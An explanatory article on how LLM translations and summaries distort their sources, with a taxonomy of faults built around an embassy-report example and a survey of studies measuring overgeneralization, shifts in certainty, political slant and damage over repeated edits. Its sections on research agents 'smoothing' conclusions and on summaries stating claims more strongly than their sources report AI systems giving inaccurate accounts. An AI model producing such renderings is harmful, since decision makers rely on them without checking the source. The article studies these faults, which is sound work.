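# When AI translations and summaries misrepresent their sources, and whether that is a failure of honesty

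## What is a faithful translation or summary, and how can one go wrong?

Machine translation converts text or speech from one language into another, and automatic summarization shortens long documents. For decades these were separate technologies, but large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do both. LLMs learn to produce text from very large collections of existing writing. American hospitals increasingly use them to draft summaries of patient records (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026, *OmitEHR*).

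The *source* is the original text or speech, and a *rendering* is a translation or summary of it. The *decision maker* is the person who acts on a rendering, such as a doctor, judge or diplomat. Decision makers use renderings because they lack the time to read the source or cannot read its language, and for the same reason they rarely check the rendering against the source.

### How a model produces a rendering

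A user gives the model the source together with an instruction, such as "translate this into English" or "summarize this in three sentences". The software splits all of this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, until a token comes up that marks the end. If $x$ stands for the source and instruction, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the rendering, then the probability of the whole rendering is

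$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The source $x$ appears in every factor, so it influences every word, but no step compares a finished sentence with the source. The calculation measures how expected a continuation is, and "will postpone" can be about as expected as "might postpone". In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued that training pushed the summarizers of their day to match a human-written summary word by word, which does not necessarily reward agreement with the document. Current models go through considerable further training, but they still generate text token by token.

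Many of the older systems that Sparck Jones (1998) surveyed in *Automatic summarising* copied whole sentences out of the source. The summaries were often incoherent, but the copying was a crude safeguard against misrepresentation because each sentence was the author's own. An LLM can reword everything, which makes summaries much more readable but removes this safeguard.

Faults are also hard to see in a translation that reads well. Translation researchers separate *fluency*, how well-formed a text is in its own language, from *adequacy*, how much of the source's meaning it carries over. A reader without the source can judge only fluency directly. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues showed 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty. They asked whether each translation seemed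 right and which of two pictures matched the message. Visitors with strong Spanish noticed every type of error. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed wrong meanings. Those with no Spanish showed no sign of noticing any errors, even clumsy phrasing that native English speakers had caught in an earlier trial of the material. Many visitors who relied on a bad translation had no way to assess it and did not assume it was correct.

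Professionals are better at spotting errors without the source. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four translators mark errors in machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese, first without the English text and a week later with it. Picinini and Castilho later judged that 325 of the 333 errors were detectable from the Portuguese alone. For example, one system used three different Portuguese words for the Great Wall of China, including the word for an interior wall, which anyone reading the whole passage could notice. The test was small, though, and unlike that inconsistency, a missing "might" usually can't be detected from the translation alone.

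### Faithful is not the same as true

*Faithfulness* is agreement between a rendering and its source, whether or not the source is true. *Factuality* is agreement between a statement and the world, whatever the source contains. An invented embassy report, one sentence long, is enough to pull them apart:

> According to two officials, the ministry might postpone the vote if the talks fail; the ministry denies this.

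Suppose the two officials made the story up and the ministry never considered a delay. A translation that carries over the whole sentence is still faithful. It may leave the decision maker with a false belief, but so would the original, and the people to question are the officials, not the translator. Now suppose that the ministry postponed a similar vote last year, that the embassy did not mention this, and that a summary reads: "The ministry, which postponed a similar vote last year, might do so again." The added statement is true but unfaithful, because the reader will attribute it to the embassy and may take it as a sign that the embassy finds the officials believable. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is unfaithful, even though water is odorless.

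Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault to add true information that the source doesn't contain. Maynez and colleagues examined a summary in which the system had supplied the year 2016 for a London mayoral election that the article left undated. They accept additions that are factual and improve the summary. Bao and colleagues call additions "benign" when world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them and a reader would find them acceptable or welcome. Accepting such additions makes more sense for a sports report than for an embassy report, where the reader needs to know what the embassy itself reported.

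Entailment provides a partial test of faithfulness. A text *entails* a statement if the text could not be true without the statement also being true. If a rendering contains a statement that its source does not entail, the model has added or changed something. A translation and its source should entail each other, since a translation should lose nothing. A summary normally can't entail its whole source, because it would have to preserve all of the source's content. For summaries, the test therefore detects additions but not omissions. If a summary of the embassy report drops only the last four words, everything that remains still follows from the original, but the reader no longer learns that anyone disputes the officials' account.

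### The kinds of distortion

Each rendering in the table damages the embassy report in one main way.

| Distortion | Faulty rendering | What the reader wrongly believes | Typical of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | "According to two officials, the ministry will postpone the vote if the talks fail; the ministry denies this." | The officials described a settled plan. | Both |
| Overgeneralization | "According to two officials, the ministry postpones votes whenever talks fail; the ministry denies this." | Postponement is a standing practice. | Summaries |
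| Emphasis shift | "The ministry denies that it might postpone the vote if the talks fail. Two officials say otherwise." | The denial is the main news, and the risk is small. | Summaries |
| Omission | "According to two officials, the ministry might postpone the vote if the talks fail." | Nobody disputes the officials' account. | Summaries |
| Misattribution | "According to the ministry, it might postpone the vote if the talks fail; two officials deny this." | The ministry has publicly raised the possibility. | Both |
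| Fabrication | "According to two officials, the ministry might postpone the vote until March if the talks fail; the ministry denies this." | The officials named a date. | Both |
| Reversed meaning | "According to two officials, the ministry might postpone the talks if the vote fails; the ministry denies this." | The vote comes first, and the talks are what might slip. | Translations |

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that limits how strongly someone makes a claim. Both "might" and "if the talks fail" are hedges here. A model can also err by strengthening a hedge. "There is a remote chance that the ministry might postpone the vote" adds doubt that the officials never expressed. Smaller errors shift the degree of uncertainty slightly. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) sorts the uncertainty in clinical notes into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and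 mentioned only as something to check. The embassy's "might" belongs with "possible". "Is likely to" would move it to "probable", and "it is unclear whether" to "indeterminate". These differences matter in a hospital, where possible pneumonia may call for more imaging and definite pneumonia for immediate treatment. When Du and colleagues had three LLMs summarize or simplify clinical documents, the errors tended toward stating uncertain claims as definite.

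Translators and summarizers can both lose a hedge, but a summarizer is trying to save words, and a sentence usually stays grammatical without its hedge. Spoken hedges seem especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that compressing the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. A summary is more likely to lose the hedge when an official says "well, I suppose they could postpone it" than when an official writes "may" in a statement.

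*Overgeneralization* occurs when a translation or summary makes a claim about more people, times or cases than the source did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, distinguish three forms. A summarizer may drop a quantifier, turning a finding about some patients into one about patients. It may change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample reads as a general truth. Or it may turn a description into a recommendation, as an embassy summary would if it ended "staff should prepare for a delayed vote", since nobody in the report recommends anything. Peters and Chin-Yee add that such wording is not always a problem. Generalizing is a common way to shorten a text, so this fault occurs mainly in summaries. Replacing "two officials" with "officials" may do no harm to a reader who does not care how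 many there were.

An *emphasis shift* changes which points look important, through selection, order or wording, and requires no false sentence. The version in the table keeps both sides of the dispute but puts the denial first, and a hurried reader may stop there. Translators have less room for this because they mostly keep the original order, though a loaded word can also shift emphasis ("claim" for "say"). Summarizers constantly have to choose what to prioritize. According to *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), LLMs keep content in a clear order of priority as the permitted length changes. Details such as a study's design and the statistical significance of its results appear mainly in summaries of 100 words or more, so readers of shorter ones tend to get the finding without the details needed to judge it.

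*Misattribution* means giving a claim to the wrong speaker, or stating as fact what the source only reports someone as saying. The table shows a swap of speakers. The second form is harder to notice, as in "The ministry might postpone the vote if the talks fail, though it denies this." This version leaves out the two officials, so the embassy itself vouches for the possibility. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, call this "claim laundering". They had three LLMs rewrite about 2,000 news articles, once as summaries and once as stories told by an assigned narrator, and other models then compared each version with its article. Claim laundering was common in both and more frequent in the summaries, whose instructions allowed less freedom.

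*Fabrication*, which many researchers call hallucination, is content with no basis in the source, such as the month of March in the table. It can occur in both translations and summaries. Maynez and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly, to cover two kinds of error. *Extrinsic* hallucinations add material from outside the source, as when an early system renamed the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel". *Intrinsic* hallucinations misuse material that the source does contain. Another of those early systems produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" from an article in which Khan was a likely candidate and Boris Johnson was the sitting mayor. Only extrinsic hallucinations are fabrications as defined here. Crediting the officials' claim to the ministry is also an intrinsic hallucination, but "misattribution" describes the error better.

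*Reversed meaning* covers lost or added negations ("The ministry might not postpone the vote"), wrong numbers ("twelve officials"), and confusion over who did what to whom. Translation is especially prone to these errors because a translator has to rebuild the grammar that carries such information. In one of the museum examples of Xiao and colleagues, the Spanish sentence *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") came out as "Write letters and signs of many languages". The Spanish verb ending shows that the speaker acted, but the English version is an instruction to someone else. By contrast, Park and colleagues found no case in which a same-language summary swapped a perpetrator and a victim.

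They did find a milder, related error that leaves out the actor: "the army burned the village" becomes "the village burned". It was rare in summaries and about six times as frequent in stories. In the embassy report, "the vote might slip if the talks fail" would make this error, because it presents a delay that the ministry would choose as something that just happens. Real renderings often combine several faults, and even short ones can. The four-word "Officials: vote will slip" omits the hedge, the condition, the ministry and its denial.

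### Why every summary leaves something out

A translation should carry over everything in its source, so a missing clause is an error. An omission from a summary is not necessarily one, because summarizing, as Sparck Jones defined it, means reducing a text "by selection and/or generalisation on what is important in the source". She dismissed the general-purpose summary as an illusion. In her account, what a summary should contain depends partly on the source but above all on the summary's purpose: the situation it will be used in, who will read it, and what they will use it for.

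Even when the source is a single sentence, like the embassy report, what a summary should keep depends on who will read it. An ambassador who meets the minister tomorrow needs the denial above all. A colleague booking flights for election observers needs to know that the date might move and what that depends on, but doesn't need to know about the officials. An analyst who tracks leaks from the ministry wants to know that there were two officials. A ten-word summary could be faithful in every word and serve one of these readers well, yet fail the other two. A user who types only "summarize this" hasn't told the model which reader the summary is for.

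Lin and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of an omission in summaries of hospital records. A sentence in the record counts as an omission if it is *salient*, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and the summary does not cover its content. They measure salience as the probability that a clinician would have included the content, given the whole record, and estimate it from summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were in wide use. The definition also explains why omissions are harder to find than fabrications. A checker can look for fabrications by searching for support for each claim in the summary, but to find omissions, the checker has to go through the entire source and decide what mattered.

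If salience is defined by past practice, anything clinicians habitually left out will count as unimportant, even if it matters. Hospitals at least have a large archive of old summaries written for a fairly stable purpose. An embassy whose reports go to an ambassador one day and a travel office the next would find it much harder to say what its summaries should have contained.

### When the hedge is part of the grammar

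Translators face a different difficulty because languages differ in what a sentence has to include. Many grammatically mark how the speaker came to know something, a feature linguists call *evidentiality*. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* reports such markers in 237 of the 418 languages it samples. English has none and relies on optional words such as "reportedly".

Turkish is the standard example. *Ahmet geldi* and *Ahmet gelmiş* both translate as "Ahmet came", but the ending *-di* suggests that the speaker witnessed the arrival, and *-miş* that the speaker inferred it or heard about it. Suppose a contact writes to the embassy in Turkish *Bakanlık oylamayı ertelemiş*. "The ministry postponed the vote" omits the signal that the contact did not see this happen. "The ministry reportedly postponed the vote" shows that the knowledge is indirect but may be too specific, since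 the contact might have inferred the delay from a locked chamber. A translator working from English into Turkish has to choose an ending even when the English doesn't show how the writer knows, and so may add information that the source didn't contain. *From Fables to Newspapers* (Simeonova and Arslan, 2025) describes a still finer distinction in Bulgarian, which has a past tense in which the speaker must mark information as direct, indirect or reported.

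People find this hard as well. Tosun and Filipović (2022), in *Lost in translation, apparently*, asked Turkish–English bilinguals to translate sentences about past events. In both directions, the bilinguals translated first-hand information correctly more often than second-hand information.

The Turkish endings that mark a speaker's evidence also reflect confidence, although the two are separate, since a speaker can be quite sure of something heard from a good source. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences about second-hand news. People chose the direct ending in 48.5% of cases when the news came from a trustworthy source, such as a text message from the municipality, but in only 36.5% when it came from a doubtful one, such as the lady next door. The choice of ending therefore conveys some of what "apparently"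 conveys in English, and a translator who ignores it may lose a hedge along with an attribution.

Karakaş and Şimşek then gave similar sentences to ten LLMs, none of them a leading commercial system. Several strongly favored the direct ending. The model with the most usable answers chose it over the indirect one 98.5% of the time for trusted sources and 88.9% for doubtful ones. For doubtful sources, people who used either ending were split almost evenly. Some models shifted in the wrong direction, using the direct ending more often for doubtful sources than for trusted ones. Favoring the direct ending tends to present hearsay as something witnessed, but this was a fill-in-the-blank task, so it does not show how often translations into Turkish go wrong.

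Even ordinary hedges do not correspond exactly across languages. English and French tend to use modal verbs and adverbs, while Japanese speakers often soften a claim with a particle at the end of the sentence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give lower and upper percentages for the confidence that various hedged answers conveyed. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than the others to the least certain phrasings, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. Only seven to ten people per language gave usable ratings, and because an LLM wrote the answers, the study does not follow any one hedge through translation. But it suggests that a translator could replace "almost certainly" with its closest Japanese counterpart and still leave the reader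 less convinced than the author was.

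## How often do current systems distort their sources?

Published rates of distortion range from about 2% to more than 90%. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.5% of the sentences in news summaries written by AI browsers contradicted the article. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that one AI research tool overstated its evidence in 85 to 93% of its main conclusions, depending on the set of questions. Both results can be right because the two teams set different tasks and counted different things.

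*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the view, held by some researchers, that summarization is largely solved. It traces this view to recurring findings that people tend to prefer LLM summaries to human-written ones, that LLM judges (models that grade other models' output) also score them higher, and that they contain fewer fabrications. These findings don't settle whether LLM summaries are faithful, because people may prefer a summary that reads well, LLM judges can favor their own writing, and a summary with no fabrications can still drop every hedge in its source.

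### Overgeneralization in science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their source texts. Of these summaries, 4,300 condensed the abstracts of 200 recent papers, half from four leading medical journals and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals. The other 600 condensed full-length clinical articles. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024 and six in March 2025.

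Two coders marked whether the conclusions of each text contained a claim without its quantifier, a present-tense claim about results, or a recommendation. A summary counted as overgeneralized if it contained at least one of these and its abstract contained none. A third coder checked 100 texts without knowing where each summary came from, and agreed closely with the other two. The table gives the rates of overgeneralization for the six newer models on the 100 medical abstracts.

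| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

The medical abstracts are the more informative half of the sample because only 20 of them already contained a generalized conclusion. In contrast, 88 of the 100 abstracts from the other journals did, which left the models little to generalize. Six of the ten models generalized significantly more than the abstracts did; GPT-3.5 Turbo and all three Claude models did not.

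Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company. With a plain request, generalized conclusions were more common in LLaMA summaries than in medical abstracts, by 31 percentage points for LLaMA 2 and 69 points for LLaMA 3.3. For Claude, the gap rose from −1 point with Claude 2 to 20 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, with a smaller gap than GPT-4 Turbo or ChatGPT-4o.

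The most common change was the loss of a quantifier. Peters and Chin-Yee break the figures down only for the older models. At most 5% of those models' summaries added a recommendation that the abstract had not made. Losing details can still be serious. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, in young people with type 2 diabetes who were or were not taking certain other drugs. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

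For the 100 full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts' summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles. The LLM summaries did, and compared with the experts' they had an odds ratio of 4.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70. If $p$ is the share of summaries with a generalized conclusion, then

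$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_{\text{LLM}}/(1-p_{\text{LLM}})}{p_{\text{expert}}/(1-p_{\text{expert}})}.$$

The odds ratio of 4.85 is easy to misread as "nearly five times as many". If 20% of the experts' summaries had generalized, for example, about 55% of the LLMs' summaries would have, which is less than three times as many.

The figure also combines models with very different results. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 400 of the 600 article summaries, in four runs, and its odds ratios against the experts ranged from about 2 to 6. ChatGPT-4o's was about 17 and DeepSeek's about 29. The comparison included no Claude models, so it doesn't show that LLMs in general do worse than experts.

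Temperature and the wording of the request both made a difference. *Temperature* controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, but most chatbot apps do not let users change the temperature. When the request told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion roughly doubled. Five of the six models that received this request got worse, DeepSeek by far the most, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Asking the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

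### When a broader claim is an error

Some of the changes that the coders marked would mislead few readers, if any. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. This shift from past to present tense counts as an overgeneralization.

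Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, bases a general objection on such cases. He argues that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a scientific paper, and that the same researchers routinely go much further in the discussion section. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. But when summaries are compared with abstracts, any interpretation is coded as a mistake, whether it is an exaggeration or a reasonable inference.

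Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this. They accept that broad claims can be well supported and useful, but they compared summaries with the original papers and did not check whether the papers' own claims were well supported or useful. If someone asks only for a summary of a text, a claim broader than the text's own is a fault even if it is true.

This seems the right baseline for a decision maker, who will attribute the broader claim to the people who ran the study. But the rates then measure how often the wording changed, so the coffee summary counts as much as the dulaglutide summary. The baseline also varies by field. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that claims, as rated by an LLM, tend to be weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. The same model might therefore get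 a different rate on papers from other fields.

### Newer models and overstated certainty

Companies have since replaced every model in that study. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the paper itself with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the kinds of generalization flagged in the study did not reliably appear. He calls this one-article check anecdotal. Two larger studies from 2026 looked for related faults in newer models, but neither repeated the original study's coding.

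Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often a rewritten sentence sounds more or less certain than the original. They had models paraphrase single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. The models also rewrote the research sentences for a newspaper and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. An LLM judge compared each original with its rewrite, without labels showing which was which. The team also asked 129 people to rate 240 of the pairs. People agreed only weakly with one another about which sentence was more certain, and the judge's ratings were closer to their average than a typical person's were.

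Among the larger models, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of the research findings it rewrote as news, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rates were lower, from 19 to 27%, when the models paraphrased radiology sentences. Most of the models studied strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, but in its news versions GPT-5.4 weakened about 31% of the findings and strengthened 15%. Journalistic style may explain some of the changes. When Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to news sentences that journalists had written about the findings, it found a change in only 24%, although the journalists were not trying to restate one particular sentence.

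The rates were lower for whole documents than for sentences. When five smaller models worked from 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, and increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. This is closer to what Peters and Chin-Yee measured, and the result is in the same direction. But the team validated its judge less thoroughly for documents than for sentences, and calls these results initial evidence.

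The newer study does not support the older study's advice to use temperature 0 and avoid asking for accuracy. Its models distorted certainty more often at temperature 0. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the average rate of distortion fell from 64% to 42% for news versions and from 51% to 40% for paraphrases. The two studies measured different faults in different models, so neither result refutes the other, but users today have little reason to follow the older advice.

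Singha Roy and colleagues tested still newer systems on a harder task, in which a research agent searches for documents, reads some of them and writes a long report with citations. They looked for *smoothing*, their term for a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents together justify. A model first extracted the main conclusions from each report. One agent then searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge compared the conclusion with all this evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially misleading.

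Across four sets of questions, 25 to 27% of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Severe cases, with scores of 4 or 5, were much less common. They made up at most 3% of Sol's conclusions and at most 9% of Opus's, but 22 to 35% of Gemini's.

Ordinary summaries would probably have lower rates, because these agents had to reconcile many documents and the researchers examined only conclusions, where overstatement is most likely. Still, the results show that the problem did not disappear with the models of early 2025. They are also evidence against the earlier advice to use Claude, since Opus 5.5 smoothed about twice as many of its conclusions as Sol did.

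### News summaries in web browsers

Xia and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion. They had the AI built into each of three browsers, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, summarize 13,777 political news articles from 15 American outlets. This produced 41,331 summaries, all from February and March 2026. GPT-5.5 then split each summary into sentences and labeled each one as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or impossible to verify from it. On a sample of 880 sentences, these labels matched a human's 94% of the time.

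On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary. It contradicted 2.5%, and the remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, followed by Comet with 83.4% and Chrome with 76.6%. The political leaning of the outlet made no significant difference to accuracy.

The same results look worse when counted by summary instead of by sentence. Summaries in the hand-checked sample averaged about ten sentences, so even a low error rate per sentence leaves few summaries without an error. Every sentence was supported in 42% of Comet's summaries, 25% of Edge's and 12% of Chrome's, even though Edge had the highest share of supported sentences.

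Of the 880 sentences sampled from 90 summaries, 163 were faulty. Only nine contained outright fabrications, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten had one. The most common fault, found in 51 sentences, was a wrong attribution. Typically, the article reported different statements from two people, and the summary credited both statements to both people. Xia and colleagues regard most of the faults as relatively minor, which seems fair for casual news reading. But a wrong attribution would not be minor in the embassy report about the postponed vote, where the reader needs to know whether the ministry or the two officials raised the possibility.

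The BBC got less reassuring results a year earlier, in early 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee report that it found misrepresentation rates of 15% for OpenAI's models, 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Copilot and 34% for Gemini. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, also published an international study of AI assistants in 2025. Both tests used questions about the news, and Xia and colleagues point out that the assistants had to find and combine sources to answer them. A browser that summarizes the page on the screen can't pick a bad source or mix up two articles. The browser's models were also about a year newer. Because both the task and the models differed, the gap between the results doesn't show how much the assistants improved.

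The contrast with the science summaries has other causes. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a whole summary as faulty if it contained a single broadened conclusion, while Xia and colleagues averaged over sentences, most of which report simple facts. The coders of the science summaries also looked specifically for changes of tense and missing quantifiers, and a judge that only checks whether an article supports the facts in a sentence may miss some of these. Finally, news articles mostly report particular events, so a model has fewer chances to turn a result from one sample into a general claim.

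Like the entailment test, checking a summary sentence by sentence misses omissions. "Broadly accurate" therefore means that most of what the summaries contain is in the article, though they may leave out what the reader needed to know.

### Political slant

A summary can also get an article's facts right but change its slant. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the political leaning of every article and summary. On average, 31% of the slanted articles got a more neutral summary, and about 95% of the neutral articles got a neutral one. Anger faded more often, in 56% of the articles that expressed it.

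The browsers toned down 41% of the articles favorable to Republicans but only 23% of those critical of Republicans. Part of this difference reflects how journalists write. In a small sample the team read, praise often lay in the framing, which summaries tend to drop, while criticism was often the substance of the article, which summaries keep. This doesn't fully explain why Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but 34% of left-leaning ones, a gap the other two browsers did not show.

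Whether this is a fault depends on what the reader wants from the summary. Someone who wants to know what happened may be better off with less slant. Someone who wants to know what a newspaper is arguing is misled, because the summary makes an opinionated article look detached. This is an emphasis shift, which a change in order alone can cause. One article reported that a fire was under control before explaining how it had started. The summaries began with the outbreak, and the model that rated emotions rated them as more fearful than the article.

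*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also reports a pull toward the center. Nine models summarized 1,000 news articles under four instructions: to be faithful, or to write from a centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning perspective. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled each summary as left, center or right. When five of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were told to be faithful, their summaries matched the article's label only 41 to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

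The judge may be responsible for much of this apparent drift. On a separate set of full articles, Gemini 3 Pro's ratings agreed only modestly with the labels, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so it would often have mislabeled even a perfectly faithful summary. The results for deliberately slanted summaries are more convincing. When asked for a right-leaning summary, GPT-5 produced one that the judge rated right-leaning 61% of the time, compared with 89% for left-leaning summaries. The judge rated most of the misses as center and few as the opposite side. Grok 4 followed these instructions more often, at 83% for right-leaning summaries and 95% for left-leaning ones, so the leftward tendency is not equally strong in every model.

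### Summaries compared with stories

A model might be expected to distort more when its task is freer. Park and colleagues' comparison of summaries with stories tests this. They used GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The summaries were long, about 55% of the length of the article. For each text, the two models that had not written it checked for six kinds of distortion.

| Distortion | Summaries | Stories |
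|---|---|---|
| States a reported claim as plain fact | 45% | 34% |
| Omits substantial content | 44% | 33% |
| Adds material that the article lacks | 42% | 55% |
| Weakens a link between cause and effect | 2% | 17% |
| Leaves out who committed a harmful act | 1% | 8% |
| Swaps perpetrator and victim | 0% | 1% |

Summaries look surprisingly bad in the upper half of the table, partly because of a rule in the researchers' test. The judges excused an omission in a story if the narrator could not have known the missing information. They excused more than half of the omissions they found in stories and none in summaries. Without this rule, stories would have had a higher rate of omissions than summaries.

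The judges also disagreed widely. The 42% for added material is an average over three judges with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so a strict judge and a lenient one would report very different rates for the same summaries. The results in the lower half of the table are more reliable, since stories came out worse with every judge. The danger there is specific to storytelling. When a story changed how responsible the perpetrator looked, and the judges could tell in which direction, it made the perpetrator look less responsible about two-thirds of the time.

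Ordinary fact-checking does little to catch distortions of responsibility. Park and colleagues found 562 stories about harmful events that did not contradict the article, and at least one judge flagged such a distortion in 34% of them. Two judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 of the 562 (about 5%), so the 34% figure depends on accepting a single judge's verdict.

### Damage over long editing jobs

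Many people now ask a model to keep working on a document, and small errors can build up. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts to sheet music. The benchmark tests editing, so its results are not error rates for summaries or translations. But a user who relies on the edited document without rereading it is in much the same position as a decision maker who relies on a summary or translation.

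The researchers told each model to edit a document and then undo the edit. For example, a model split a charity's ledger into files by type of expense, then merged the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original, so the researchers could score any model by comparing the final document with the first, without writing out correct answers. The idea comes from machine translation, where testers translate a text into another language and back.

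After one such round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 scored about 95% on average. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, they averaged 75%, while the average for all 19 models was about 50%. The damage came mostly from occasional severe errors. Python code was the only kind of document that most of the models could edit without significant loss.

The 25% loss reflects errors weighted by their importance, not the share of words that were wrong. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring method for each kind of document. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all. The 20 edits were demanding, and all three leading models have since had successors. The more lasting result is that a short test can hide large differences. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5 and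 91.1%, but finished at 48 and 64%.

Belem and colleagues saw a similar build-up of smaller changes. After Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a set of radiology sentences once, 20% of them sounded more certain than the originals. That share rose to 40% after the model paraphrased its own output four more times. But with research findings, nearly all the change came in the first round.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

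The biggest obstacle to comparing error rates is that some count sentences and others count whole summaries. In the hand-checked browser summaries, about 6% of sentences had an attribution error. If such errors fell at random, roughly 44% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Park and colleagues found that about 45% of summaries stated a reported claim as fact. The two faults are not identical, so the match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how rates of 6% and 45% can describe summaries of similar quality.

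System rankings don't carry over between tasks either. Google's systems came last in the BBC's test, in the browser audit and among the research agents, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first at long editing tasks. An average across tasks would hide this and would depend mainly on which tasks researchers happened to study.

None of these figures should be used as an error rate for translation. Belem and colleagues, Xia and colleagues and Park and colleagues all worked with English texts, and translation has typical faults of its own, such as reversed meanings. No single rate would describe translation, because models handle some language pairs much better than others. The rate depends just as much on the choice of test sentences, since sentences that earlier systems got wrong will produce a far higher rate than ordinary documents.

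| Task | Models | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing medical abstracts (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Six models from early 2025, plain request | Summaries with a generalized conclusion that the abstract lacked | 14–71% |
| Rewriting research findings as news (Belem and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Sentences with changed certainty | 46–70% |
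| Paraphrasing radiology reports (Belem and colleagues) | The same three models | Sentences with changed certainty | 19–27% |
| Writing research reports from many documents (Singha Roy and colleagues) | Seven systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | Main conclusions materially stronger than the evidence | 23–93% |
| Answering questions about the news (BBC, cited by Peters and Chin-Yee) | Four companies' assistants, early 2025 | Misrepresentations | 15–34% |
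| Summarizing a news article (Xia and colleagues) | Chrome, Edge and Comet, early 2026 | Sentences that the article did not fully support | 12–23% |
| The same summaries (Xia and colleagues) | The same browsers | Summaries with at least one such sentence | 58–88% |
| The same summaries (Xia and colleagues) | The same browsers | Slanted articles with a more neutral summary | 31% on average |
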